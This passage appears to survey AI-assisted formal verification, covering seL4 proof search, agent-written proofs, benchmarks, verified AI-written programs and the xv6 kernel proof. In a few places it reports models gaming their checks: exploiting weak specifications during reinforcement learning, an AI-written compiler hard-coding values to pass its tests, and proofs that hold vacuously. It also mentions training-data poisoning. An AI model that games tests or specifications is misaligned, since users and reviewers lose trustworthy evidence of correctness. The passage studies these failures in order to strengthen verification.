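2. Isabelle runs every step.
3. The program tries to repair steps that fail. If a tactic doesn't fit the goal, it combines the same lemmas with 12 common tactics. If a lemma doesn't exist, it substitutes real ones with similar names.
4. It discards duplicates, and any goal for which Isabelle's testing tools find a counterexample.
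5. It ranks the remaining proofs by the average log-probability of their steps:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps so far, and $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the AI model gave to step $a_t$ when the goal was $s_t$. Dividing by $L$ keeps the score from penalising a proof just for being long. If the search fails, Sledgehammer tries to finish the 16 unfinished proofs with the best scores. Sledgehammer is an Isabelle tool that selects relevant lemmas and calls automatic solvers.

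Filtering removes much wasted work. For one theorem about signed overflow, the AI model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2 percent led to duplicates, and 52.3 percent of the rest led to goals with counterexamples.

The system proved 77.6 percent of about 2,800 seL4 theorems, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3 percent. It proved 69.8 percent of the theorems from parts of seL4 that were absent from the training data. But most of the theorems have short proofs. The system proved only about 20 percent of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines, and the theorems it proved account for 36.2 percent of the lines in the human proofs.

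He and colleagues also estimate that the system cuts experts' proof-writing effort by 79.8 percent, based on how much of each human proof the system needs before it can finish the rest. This figure is misleading because it counts a one-line proof as much as a long one. Theorems that the system proves unaided account for 77.6 of the 79.8 percentage points. Even when given the first 90 percent of every human proof, the system finished only 86 percent of the theorems. The 36.2 percent is a better guide to the labour saved.

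The failures suggest that the system plans poorly. About 96 percent of the failed searches whose depth was recorded went more than ten steps deep before running out of budget. In a separate set of failures, 61 percent of the rejected steps used a lemma, method or constant that did not exist.

### General coding agents

Aria leaves the planning to the agent. Kan and colleagues tested it on Iris, a Rocq framework for separation logic that many projects use to verify concurrent programs. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and asked the agent to write new ones. It proved every lemma, 79.2 percent of them on the first attempt. The proofs took about 380 hours of the AI model's time, an average of about five minutes per lemma, although the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours.

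Iris is public, so Claude Opus 4.7, the AI model behind the agent, may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues blocked the agent's access to the network and the version history, and found that all but the trivial proofs differed from the originals. They also gave Aria 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, and it proved them all. This is fairly strong evidence that Aria wasn't simply recalling proofs, although Rocq proofs of much the same facts existed.

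Kan and colleagues conclude that imposing a proof strategy on the AI model is unnecessary and even limiting. Other results are mixed. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) compared a plain agent with a search that branches between several agents. The search solved more of the moderately difficult problems and used fewer tokens (the word fragments that AI models process), but the plain agent did better on the hardest problems, where long uninterrupted work mattered most.

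Yao and colleagues found a much larger benefit from structure. Their system, CoCo-Prover, keeps a graph of goals and lemmas, chooses which to work on, and decides how much of its budget to use on each. It finished up to 26 of the 43 repositories in the Vero benchmark when the programs were already written, while plain coding agents using the same AI models finished at most three. In Ye and colleagues' own test, however, a plain coding agent running GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting finished 25 of the 43. The tests had different budgets, but a stronger AI model seems able to replace much of the structure.

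General agents have probably overtaken specialised step-by-step search. In tests by He and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 could not prove a seL4 lemma that experts prove in three steps, even after several rounds of error messages. Kan and colleagues report that Opus 4.7 reliably wrote Iris proofs of more than 200 lines. The two studies used different libraries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

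### Training with the checker as reward

The checker can also help to train the AI model. In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used Dafny's verifier for the scores, with a method called GRPO. The AI model writes a group of answers to the same task, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

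$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every answer fails, all the rewards are equal and the AI model learns nothing, so tasks far beyond its ability are useless for training.

Tan's first run raised the verified reward from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the AI model was often exploiting weak specifications. For example, if a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Tan then removed underspecified and exploitable tasks and let the AI model revise its answers after seeing the verifier's errors. On the cleaner tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent, a more believable measure of what training can do. A loophole in a specification does more damage in training than in a single proof,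 because training rewards the AI model each time it exploits it.

### Benchmarks and what they leave out

Researchers compare these systems on program-proof benchmarks. In the benchmark from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a system must write a program and prove that it meets a given specification. VeriBench has the same task in Lean, and *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi et al.) reports scores on it.

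| Benchmark | Task | Size | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Add the annotations that Dafny needs | 782 programs | 89.2% | *A benchmark for vericoding* |
| Vericoding, Lean subset | Write a program and its proof | 423 specifications | 95.0% | Yao |
| CLEVER | Prove a short function correct | 161 | 100% | Yao and colleagues |
| Verina | Prove a short function correct | 189 | 100% | Yao and colleagues |
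| AlgoVeri | Prove a classical algorithm correct | 77 | 100% proved or refuted | Ganguly and colleagues |
| NTP4VC | Prove conditions that a tool generated from programs | 600 | 99.5% proved or refuted | Ganguly and colleagues |
| VeriBench | Write a function and its proof | 153 | 0.7% | Amrollahi and colleagues |
| AEGIS | Prove properties of translated Rust programs | 2,000 | 52.7% | Ganguly and colleagues |
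| Vero | Write and prove a whole repository | 43 | 27 finished | Ye and colleagues |

CLEVER, Verina, AlgoVeri and NTP4VC are saturated, and the Lean part of the vericoding benchmark nearly is. On VeriBench, Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 up to 50 attempts at each proof, and each model proved one task. That score is probably far out of date, because the same method proved only 15 to 19 percent of Verina, which later agents solved completely.

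Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS because existing tasks were no longer hard for EasyProver. In AEGIS, a tool translates ordinary Rust programs into Lean, so the proofs must handle fixed-width integers, array bounds and loops that change memory. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 66.7 percent of the statements about easy programming problems and 37.6 percent of those about hard ones.

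Vero gives the best evidence that performance on short tasks is a poor predictor of performance on large systems. GPT-5.5 met 87.3 percent of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 repositories. If failures had been independent, the agent would have finished a repository with the average 63 specifications about once in 5,000 attempts. It did far better because the failures were concentrated in certain repositories, where the unproved specifications typically depended on the same few missing invariants.

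Ye and colleagues also looked at how long a chain of helper lemmas, each building on another, a specification needed. In runs by the other agents and settings, when the agent also wrote the code, specifications that needed no helper lemmas passed 84 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those that needed a chain of four or more. Short tasks rarely need such chains, and they never require an agent to keep hundreds of proofs consistent while the code changes. Even Vero is easier than a kernel in one important respect, because it leaves out concurrent programs.

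The Iris result has a similar limitation. Experts had already chosen the definitions, stated all 4,257 lemmas and put them in an order that worked. Aria's success also depends heavily on how experts divide the work. The Lean version of Iris splits 49 Rocq lemmas into 72 smaller ones, and Aria proved 90.3 percent of the smaller lemmas on its first attempt, compared with 75.5 percent of the originals.

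### Will cheap proofs make verification ordinary?

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He wrote that most developers skip it because they expect proofs to cost more than the bugs the proofs would prevent. Few projects could justify verification at seL4's rate of half a person-day per line of code. AI makes proofs cheaper and also increases the need for them, since a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. Kleppmann expected writing specifications to remain hard, and thought that culture would soon be a bigger obstacle to verification than technology.

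Evidence from 2026 supports him on the cost of short proofs. Yao et al. proved all 189 Verina tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for about \$80, or 42 cents each. Proof searches by He et al. with commercial AI models cost about \$4.10 per theorem. At that price, one attempt at each of the 29,125 theorems in their seL4 dataset would cost about \$120,000. However, the best version they tested with a commercial model proved only about half of the theorems in its sample.

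Agents have made each line of proof easier to write but have not reduced the number of lines. GPT-5.5's median output on Vero was 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof, a ratio of about 17. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about the small teaching kernel xv6 with 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code. That ratio, 240, is about ten times seL4's.

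The need for expert guidance has fallen more slowly than the price. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher at the verification company Galois describes using Claude Code in 2025 to formalise a paper about concurrent programs. The agent wrote almost all of the 2,535 lines of Lean, but the researcher directed it step by step as a "project manager" and thought that working by hand would have been faster. The most serious errors were rare conceptual mistakes that Lean accepted. The agent recorded them in comments and later relied on those comments.

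By 2026, experts were writing much less of the proof but still designing it. Paraskevopoulou wrote none of the 7,800 lines, but gave the agent an earlier proof to use as a template. That proof was about a closely related part of the same compiler and had taken experts several months. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes "supervised proof maintenance" for a garbage collector written in C, with people supplying the goal, the design constraints and corrections. For xv6, people laid out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their prompts totalled about three times the length of the resulting paper.

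Kleppmann was therefore right that proofs would become much cheaper, but too optimistic if he meant that only the top-level specification would still need an expert. In large proofs, people have also had to choose the layers, invariants and intermediate specifications. Any comparison between the cost of proofs and the cost of bugs should include their time and account for the variation between tasks. *please measure verification burden*, a forum post, asks researchers to publish the cost of each proof divided by the cost of writing the program, and warns that averages hide a few very expensive cases.

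Cheaper proofs also don't remove one of the obstacles Kleppmann identified, which is that users often bear the cost of a bug. A company can therefore save money by skipping even a cheap proof.

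## Programs that AI writes together with their proofs

AI agents can already write large programs without proofs. In February 2026, parallel Claude agents finished a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. The work took two weeks and cost under \$20,000. The compiler can build a bootable Linux kernel and the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis. Leroy's C compiler, CompCert, took about 3 person-years, but three quarters of its lines are proof, while the agents' compiler has no proof.

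Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) presents the compiler as a warning. De Moura argues that people stop reading AI-written code once it is usually right, and that tests can't replace that reading because an AI system can fit a program to any fixed set of tests. He reports that this compiler contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. An attacker who poisoned an AI model's training data could also plant bugs that the known tests miss. De Moura proposes making agents prove their code correct.

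De Moura created Lean, so he has a stake in this remedy, but his point about tests holds whichever proof tool people use. His claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is too strong, because the AI model in Tan's experiment gamed its proofs by exploiting weak specifications.

Nobody appears to have proved the compiler correct since. The closest work is a bounded check in *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found seven defects. The paper puts the compiler at about 50,000 lines of Rust, half de Moura's figure, and neither source explains how the lines were counted.

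Companies also deploy AI-written code without proofs. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes replacing the Python program through which customers reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Checking that it behaved like the old program was harder, because users of a live system rely on quirks that no test suite covers. Anthropic compared the two versions and had agents track down the differences. Such a comparison can only reveal differences on the requests it includes.

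### Bounded model checking of AI-written code

Sun and colleagues built BMC-Agent, which combines AI agents with bounded model checkers such as CBMC. They noticed that AI models often leave a function's safety conditions to its callers. One example comes from VibeOS, a 15,000-line operating system written in C with a lot of help from AI. The function `read_u32` reads four bytes through a pointer `p` without checking that four bytes are there. BMC-Agent handles it like this:

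1. An agent proposes a precondition, which is that `p` is not null.
2. CBMC finds a counterexample. If `p` leads to fewer than four readable bytes, the read of `p[3]` runs off the end.
3. The system checks whether any caller in the program can pass such a pointer, and finds none.
4. The agent strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes.
5. CBMC shows that the function is safe under the new precondition. When it later checks the callers, it can replace the function's code with a short stand-in based on its postcondition.

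The fourth step is risky because a strong enough precondition makes any counterexample disappear, including one that reveals a real bug. BMC-Agent therefore uses a solver to check that known callers meet the new precondition, but callers added later might violate it.

The researchers ran BMC-Agent on 600 VibeOS functions. This took 14 hours and cost an estimated \$90, or 15 cents per function. Merging and filtering reduced the 3,670 raw counterexamples to 43 candidate bugs, and the researchers confirmed 21 of them by reading the source code. In one, the program loader writes past the end of the memory it has mapped. In another, the network code uses a length field from an incoming packet without checking it. BMC-Agent also works on code that people wrote, and Linux maintainers have accepted 14 fixes based on its findings.

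FM-Agent, an earlier system in which an AI model checks the code without a solver, confirmed 20 of 120 candidate bugs in VibeOS. In six of the 20, the code did not behave as documented. For example, a sound driver reported success after part of a transfer had failed. BMC-Agent confirmed no bugs of this kind. It is better at finding illegal memory accesses and arithmetic errors than at finding code that has neither but still does the wrong thing.

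A clean result from BMC-Agent also applies only up to a fixed number of loop passes. If a packet parser loops once for each entry in a packet and the bound is ten passes, the result covers packets with up to ten entries, and an eleventh could still cause an error. The result also depends on preconditions that an agent inferred from the code. Nobody has compared these preconditions with what the operating system's designer intended.

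### lean-zip and its round-trip theorem

An unbounded proof needs a language with precise rules, and one way to get it is to port the program to a proof assistant. De Moura describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, who works at the organisation that develops Lean. A Claude agent converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, into a Lean version called lean-zip, with little human guidance. The agent wrote a readable implementation, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem, in ordinary notation, is that for every string of bytes $d$ and every compression level $\ell$,

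$$|d| < 2^{30} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = \text{ok}(d)$$

Here $|d|$ is the length of $d$ in bytes, so the theorem covers inputs smaller than one gibibyte. "ok" means that the decompressor finished without an error. The size limit comes from the proof, not the zlib format. The agent used "fuel", a counter that decreases at each step, to let Lean verify that a function terminates, and the limit guarantees that the counter doesn't run out before the function finishes. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

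The theorem rules out a serious failure, in which a program compresses a file and can never recover it. But it is weaker than functional correctness, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It doesn't show that the compressed data is smaller, that other zlib programs can read it, or that the decompressor handles a malformed file properly. The tests give some evidence on these points. The theorem also covers only the Lean code, and *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime that the code runs on.

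### A processor interpreter extracted from Rocq

A second route is to write the program and prove it correct in a proof assistant, then translate it into an ordinary programming language. This translation, called extraction, discards the proofs. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, used extraction to build an interpreter for RV32I, the basic 32-bit instruction set of RISC-V processors. The interpreter reads machine instructions and carries them out as the processor would.

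Their system separates pure functions, which compute a result from their inputs and change nothing, from everything else. Each of the 47 instructions becomes a pure function that takes the machine's state, such as its registers and memory, and returns a new state. A small, unverified C++ layer handles input and output.

Take JALR, which jumps to an address and saves the way back. Its inputs are two register numbers, $rs1$ and $rd$, and an offset. If $x$ is the old contents of the registers and $pc$ is the address of the current instruction, the new values are

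$$pc' = \text{clear}_0\big((x[rs1] + \text{offset}) \bmod 2^{32}\big), \qquad x'[rd] = (pc + 4) \bmod 2^{32}$$

where $\text{clear}_0$ sets the last bit to 0. The second equation doesn't apply when $rd$ is register 0, which always holds zero. The agent proved both equations, and also that memory and all the other registers stay the same.

Proving these equations would expose an easy mistake. A programmer might save the return address before calculating the jump target. If $rd$ and $rs1$ are the same register, saving the return address overwrites the address needed to calculate the target. Tests that always used different registers would still pass, but the proof of the first equation would fail.

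Claude Opus 4.7 completed the project within 30 minutes, and nobody edited or reviewed its work along the way. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, made up of 116 lines of data types, 821 of functions, and 922 of specifications and proofs. Extraction produced 2,848 lines of C++, and the unverified layer added 88. The finished interpreter passed 265 tests. It also ran without crashing or hanging during 12 hours of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs.

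The interpreter has about 1.1 lines of specification and proof for each line of function code, compared with a proof ratio of 23 for seL4. This is partly because pure functions are easy to reason about and partly because many of the properties closely resemble the code. For example, the property for JALR's jump address uses the same helper functions as the program, so proving it takes little more than expanding definitions. The agent wrote the program, the specification and the tests, so if it had misread the RISC-V manual, it could have made the same mistake in all three. A proof against a formal RISC-V model written by other people would be much stronger evidence of correctness.

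The result also relies on the extraction tool. For example, the tool turns Rocq's unlimited integers into 64-bit ones, which is safe only if every intermediate value fits.

Fang and Xiong gave an agent using Dafny the same task and time limit, and the agent failed. When Dafny's solver timed out, it gave no useful reason, so the agent kept trying variations that also timed out. Rocq showed the agent exactly which goal it still had to prove. Fang and Xiong conclude that proof assistants suit agents better than solver-based verifiers, but one run of each is weak evidence.

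### A Python interpreter in verified Rust

Agents have also succeeded with Verus, a solver-based verifier that works directly on Rust code and so needs no extraction. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) is mostly about existing libraries, but the project also produced a new program. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes it as an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust by AI, with a Verus proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python implementation.

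The hard part is defining "correct". *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that Python has no precise written definition, and in practice the language is whatever CPython does. A proof therefore needs a formal description of CPython's behaviour, which could itself be wrong. To look for errors, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, leaving roughly 850 disagreements, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

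If the interpreter provably follows the description, a disagreement with CPython in a test usually means that the description is wrong or incomplete. A bug in the interpreter itself should make the proof fail. Random tests could easily miss it, because a random program rarely contains the exact combination that triggers an obscure bug.

Andrews and Zhang show how easily such a project can produce useless proofs. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean, test each copy against real Python, and prove something about it. In the first attempt, fewer than half of the functions checked in a separate review passed, although Lean had accepted every proof. One typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. The reviewing agent now rejects a function if a broken version could also satisfy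 its only theorem.

### Why new code may be easier to prove

An agent that writes a program and its proof together can choose code that is easy to reason about. The seL4 team did the same when it banned `goto` and pointers to local variables. Pure functions are even easier to reason about because they never overwrite anything. A write through one pointer can't change what another pointer reads, so the proof doesn't need separation logic.

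The agent can also change the program when a proof fails. In Fang and Xiong's system, after several failed repairs the agent compares the theorem, the function and the data types with the original requirement, and rewrites whichever is wrong. Someone verifying old code normally has to prove it correct as it stands, however awkward it is. A new function can also come with its preconditions written down, whereas BMC-Agent has to work them out from the callers.

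Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used agents to verify old C code from a compression library. The function `lzma_decode` took 1,595 agent sessions, and people had to approve the models and specifications. The theorems still depend on stated preconditions and on assumptions about other code. The RV32I interpreter, which was new code, took half an hour. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of new code, because the interpreter's 47 short, separate instructions are much easier to verify than a decompressor full of pointers.

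The Vero benchmark offers a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 finished 25 of the 43 repositories when it was given the programs, and 27 when it had to write them too. The difference is too small to show much. But writing the programs was extra work, which would have lowered the score if it hadn't also made the proofs easier.

An agent that is free to change everything may choose an easier theorem to prove as well as an easier program to verify, so someone should settle the specification before the agent starts. The new code also has to replace the old code, and Anthropic's experience with its API suggests that matching years of undocumented behaviour can take longer than writing the replacement.

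### Using a proof to optimise safely

Programmers are often reluctant to change working code, because a faster version may fail in some rare case. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. An agent can then try any optimisation, as long as it proves that the fast program always gives the same result. He reported in February 2026 that a faster version of lean-zip was being developed this way.

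Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, works through a small example called a bitset. It stores a set of whole numbers below some limit $d$ as a row of 64-bit words $w_0, w_1, \ldots$, with one bit for each number. The set that the words represent is

$$S(w) = \{\, i < d \;:\; \text{bit } (i \bmod 64) \text{ of } w_{\lfloor i/64 \rfloor} \text{ is } 1 \,\}$$

To combine two sets, the program takes the bitwise OR of each pair of words, which has a 1 wherever either word has a 1. The theorem to prove is

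$$S(v \mathbin{|} w) = S(v) \cup S(w)$$

The statement is true because the bit for $i$ is 1 on the left side exactly when it is 1 in $v$ or $w$. For numbers from 0 to 127, two machine operations replace a search through both sets. Code that uses the bitset can rely on the ordinary mathematics of sets without referring to the bits.

Even a one-line optimisation can introduce a bug. The bitset needs $d/64$ words, rounded up. Crichton's Lean version calculates this as $\lfloor (d+63)/64 \rfloor$, while the Rust version divides first and then adds 1 if there is a remainder. An agent might simplify the Rust version to match the Lean one. But Rust's integers have a fixed size, so if $d$ is $2^{64}-1$ and the addition wraps around, $d + 63$ becomes 62 and the program reserves no words. Verus rejects the change unless the agent can show that the sum always fits. No real bitset would be that large,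 but the same mistake with smaller integers causes real bugs.

The specification for this kind of work also takes little effort to write, because it always requires the new program to do what the old one did. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* calls a rule that covers a whole class of tasks a "task-level specification generator", and argues that it lets people check much more code without extra effort for each task. Verification sometimes also reveals ways to make a program faster, as Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports for parts of the Monad blockchain's code.

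A proof that two programs give the same results doesn't rule out timing leaks. An agent could speed up an encryption library by skipping work when a bit of the secret key is 0, and the equivalence proof would still succeed. The specification must also require that the running time not depend on secrets.

### The largest verified program so far

The RV32I interpreter appears to be the largest AI-written program with both a functional-correctness proof and a published size. Its 937 lines of Rocq types and functions become 2,848 lines of C++. In 2026, Fang and Xiong described it as the largest program, measured by verified core, that an agent had produced without human help. Its proof covers individual instructions and some properties of the whole machine, and it depends on a specification that no person reviewed.

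The verified Python interpreter may well be larger, but OpenNET gives no line count. The xv6 kernel is also larger, at 6,657 lines, but it began as a teaching system that people wrote. Andrews and Zhang's 613,318 lines of Lean are much larger than all of these, but they consist of copies of existing functions and proofs about them, and the accepted ones cover 16 percent of CPython.

By the same measure, CompCert's compiler is about 5,900 lines of Rocq, six times the size of the RV32I interpreter. The unverified C compiler that the Claude agents wrote is 18 to 35 times as large as the interpreter's C++, depending on whose count is right.

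## A whole operating system kernel: the xv6 proof

The xv6 kernel has fewer lines than seL4 but resembles Linux much more closely. It runs on several cores at once, takes interrupts while kernel code is running, and contains a file system and a disk driver. MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system* dates it to the summer of 2006 and names Unix Version 6 as its inspiration. Its developers wrote it for students to read and modify, without verification in mind. In 2026, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT verified it with Claude Code agents, using a framework they call MachCSL.

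### What the theorem covers

The main theorem in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* specifies which traces a person at the machine's console could observe. A trace lists every byte typed, every byte printed, and every time the power goes on or off. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the machine can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as `exec echo failed` when memory runs out.

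The theorem also covers `cat`, `grep` and `sync`, with output going to files or through pipes. It allows for a power failure at any moment. If the user types `echo again > f`, restarts the machine and types `cat f | grep a`, the correct output is still `again`.

After some inputs, the theorem no longer restricts the output. The command `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell, the program that reads the user's commands, so the machine may print anything from then on, even after a restart. The command `seccomp xx` runs an unverified program in a sandbox that stops it from opening or deleting files. The program can still write to the console and could print a fake prompt, so any output is possible until the power goes off. In both cases the kernel's own invariants still hold. If $h$ is the history of the console, the result for every execution is

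$$\text{the kernel's invariants hold, and } \ \text{disciplined}(h) \Rightarrow \text{legal}(h)$$

where "disciplined" means that the user typed only commands the theorem covers.

This is a short statement, but many kinds of bug would violate it. The kernel has to set up memory correctly, load the right program from disk, switch between processes and recover from power failures. A more general theorem about the kernel has four other consequences:

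- The kernel keeps its invariants at every instruction.
- No user program can corrupt the kernel's memory.
- The file system on disk stays consistent through any power failure.
- The kernel never triggers undefined behaviour in the hardware.

A machine that printed nothing would also satisfy the console theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore point out that anyone can run xv6 in QEMU, a program that emulates a whole computer, and see that it responds.

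### The machine in the model

The processor part of the model comes from RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard. It is written in Sail, a language for describing processors, and a tool translates it into Rocq. The model divides each instruction into steps, such as translating an address, fetching the instruction, decoding it and executing it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, serial ports, a disk controller, an interrupt controller and power failures.

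Eight cores and the devices take steps in any order, so other cores and devices may act while one core is partway through an instruction. For example, one core may change a page table, which maps programs' addresses to physical addresses, while another core's hardware is reading it. The disk controller can also write to memory while the cores are running.

Real processors delay and reorder memory accesses, which the CertiKOS model left out. In the xv6 model, memory is a numbered log of writes, and each core has a timestamp that limits how old a value it can read. Suppose `data` and `flag` both start at 0. Core A writes 1 to `data` (entry 1) and then 1 to `flag` (entry 2). Core B, whose timestamp is 0, may read the new `flag` and then the old `data`. A fence instruction between the two reads raises B's timestamp to 2, so B must then read 1 from `data`. When xv6 boots, the first core likewise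 prepares the kernel's data and then sets a flag that the other cores are waiting for.

### Separation logic inside an instruction

Nobody could examine every ordering of these steps. MachCSL uses separation logic so that a proof can cover one core at a time, as if nothing else were running. Each proof owns certain registers and memory cells, which no other core or device may change.

Locks transfer ownership between cores. A simple lock is a memory word at address $l$ that holds 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. If $P$ is ownership of the data that the lock protects, the lock's invariant is

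$$\exists v.\;\; l \mapsto v \;*\; \big((v = 0 * P) \ \lor\ v = 1\big)$$

So the invariant contains $P$ only while the lock is free. To take the lock, a core executes AMOSWAP, an instruction that writes 1 to the word and returns the old value in one indivisible action. The proof goes like this:

1. At the instant of the swap, the proof takes the word out of the invariant.
2. If the old value was 1, another core holds the lock. The word is still 1, so the invariant still holds, and the core tries again.
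3. If the old value was 0, the invariant also contained $P$. The word is now 1, so the proof can put the word back and keep $P$.
4. If $P$ is ownership of a counter, the core can now load it, add 1 and store it in three separate instructions. No other core can change the counter in between.
5. To release the lock, the proof must return $P$ before the word goes back to 0.

In MachCSL, the rule for AMOSWAP is a theorem, built from proofs about the instruction's smaller steps. Every instruction's rule also allows for interrupts before the instruction runs, after which the code may resume on a different core.

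A processor never finishes, so these rules have no postconditions. A function's specification is instead that if the processor can run safely forever from the return address, with the function's results in place, then it can run safely forever from the function's first instruction. The caller's proof shows that the first part holds, and the function's proof shows that the second part follows from it.

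Unverified user programs need a different argument because their instructions aren't known in advance. The proof considers every possible instruction at every possible address. It shows that after each one, either the program is still running with the kernel's memory untouched, or control has passed to the kernel's handler. This analysis unexpectedly revealed that a RISC-V user program can put its core to sleep with the WRS.NTO instruction. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, but the invariant had to allow it.

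Power failures destroy everything the running code owns, so the file-system proof keeps two descriptions of the disk. $D$ is what recovery would restore after a failure, and $M$ includes changes still in memory. To commit a group of changes, xv6 writes one block that lists them, and $D$ then equals $M$. A block spans two disk sectors, and the power may fail after only one is written. But the list fits in the first 124 bytes, which lie in one sector, so recovery finds either the old list or the new one.

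### From function proofs to one theorem

Each kernel function has a specification file, a description of its instructions, a proof and a link file. The proof assumes that any functions the kernel function calls meet their specifications, and the link file replaces those assumptions with proofs. The chain of proofs ends at address 0x80000000, where the processor starts at power-on.

Agents wrote the 85,030 lines of function specifications. Nobody has to trust them, because the top theorem doesn't mention them. If a specification guarantees too little, the proof of some caller fails, and if it requires something impossible, no caller can satisfy it. The top theorem also requires a proof that every invariant holds when the machine starts, using the actual bytes of the kernel and the disk image. This rules out invariants that contradict each other.

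This requirement exposed a bug in the serial port's code. Messages from the kernel and output from user programs both went to the port, but under different locks. An agent had proved each path correct separately, with each lock's invariant owning the port. The proof of the top theorem failed because both invariants could not own the same port. On a real machine, the two paths could have overflowed the port's buffer.

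People still have to check that the top theorem means what they intend. Its statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus 21,212 lines of the Sail model in Rocq. This is much less than 1.6 million lines, but far more than most readers would check carefully.

### Why the compiler is not trusted

The theorem is about the bytes in the compiled kernel, so a compiler bug that broke the kernel would make the proof fail. The compiler GCC turns xv6's 6,657 lines into 8,725 instructions, some of which look nothing like the source. For example, xv6 finds a process's position in a table by dividing a distance in bytes, $\delta$, by 360, the size of an entry. GCC avoids the slow division instruction. It divides by 8 with a shift and then multiplies by a constant $M$ chosen so that

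$$45M = 14 \cdot 2^{64} + 1$$

Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers discards multiples of $2^{64}$, so multiplying a multiple of 45 by $M$ has the same effect as dividing it by 45. If $\delta = 720$, the shift gives 90, and $90M = 28 \cdot 2^{64} + 2$, which leaves 2. This works only because $\delta$ is always a multiple of 360, which the proof had to establish.

seL4's binary proofs build on its proof about the C code, and *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) reports that RISC-V was the first 64-bit architecture to have one. The xv6 proof doesn't use a formal description of C at all. A second team has since chosen the binary level for ordinary Linux programs on x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the smaller trusted base as a reason, along with the freedom to verify programs from any compiler or language.

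The trusted base of the xv6 proof still includes Rocq's proof checker, the Sail model, the tool that translates the model, and a Python script that copies the compiled kernel into Rocq.

### Testing the model against hardware

To test the model, Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short assembly programs that each write their results to a 4 KB page of memory. They ran the programs on QEMU, on a VisionFive 2 circuit board with a RISC-V processor, and on a simulation of CVA6, another RISC-V processor design. For each page they observed, they tried to prove in Rocq that the model could produce it. If the model couldn't, the theorem might not cover something that a real machine does.

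The tests found 35 discrepancies. Most were minor, but a few showed that the model was too simple:

- The model's disk handled requests in order, while QEMU sometimes reordered them.
- In the original memory model, all cores saw writes in a single order. QEMU, running on an x86 machine, produced results that this model did not allow.
- The circuit board kept executing old instructions after a program had overwritten them, because its instruction cache does not automatically follow changes in memory.

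Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the model to allow all three behaviours and revised the proofs. The instruction cache mattered most because xv6 had a bug there. After loading a new program, the kernel did not clear the cache, so a core could run leftover instructions from an earlier program. A proof using a simpler model of the cache would have succeeded despite the bug.

Some gaps remain. The Sail model's cache of address translations always has 64 entries in a fixed arrangement, and one test on QEMU gave a result the model can't produce. The proof requires every cached translation to agree with the page table, which suggests it could be extended to other caches, but the present theorem doesn't cover them. The disk model has been tested only against QEMU, not against a physical disk.

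### Thirteen bugs

The work uncovered 13 bugs, 10 of them in the kernel. In the table, "panic" means the kernel deliberately stops after finding something wrong.

| Component | Bug | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| File system | Freed a deleted file's record too early | Record lost until restart |
| File system | Allowed new files inside deleted directories | Panic |
| File system | Let the count of a file's names overflow | Panic |
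| File system | Did not log a partly completed write | File contents could later revert |
| Scheduler | Turned interrupts back on at the wrong time | Core could miss a wake-up and go to sleep |
| Processes | Changed a process's parent without the right lock | Unprotected shared data |
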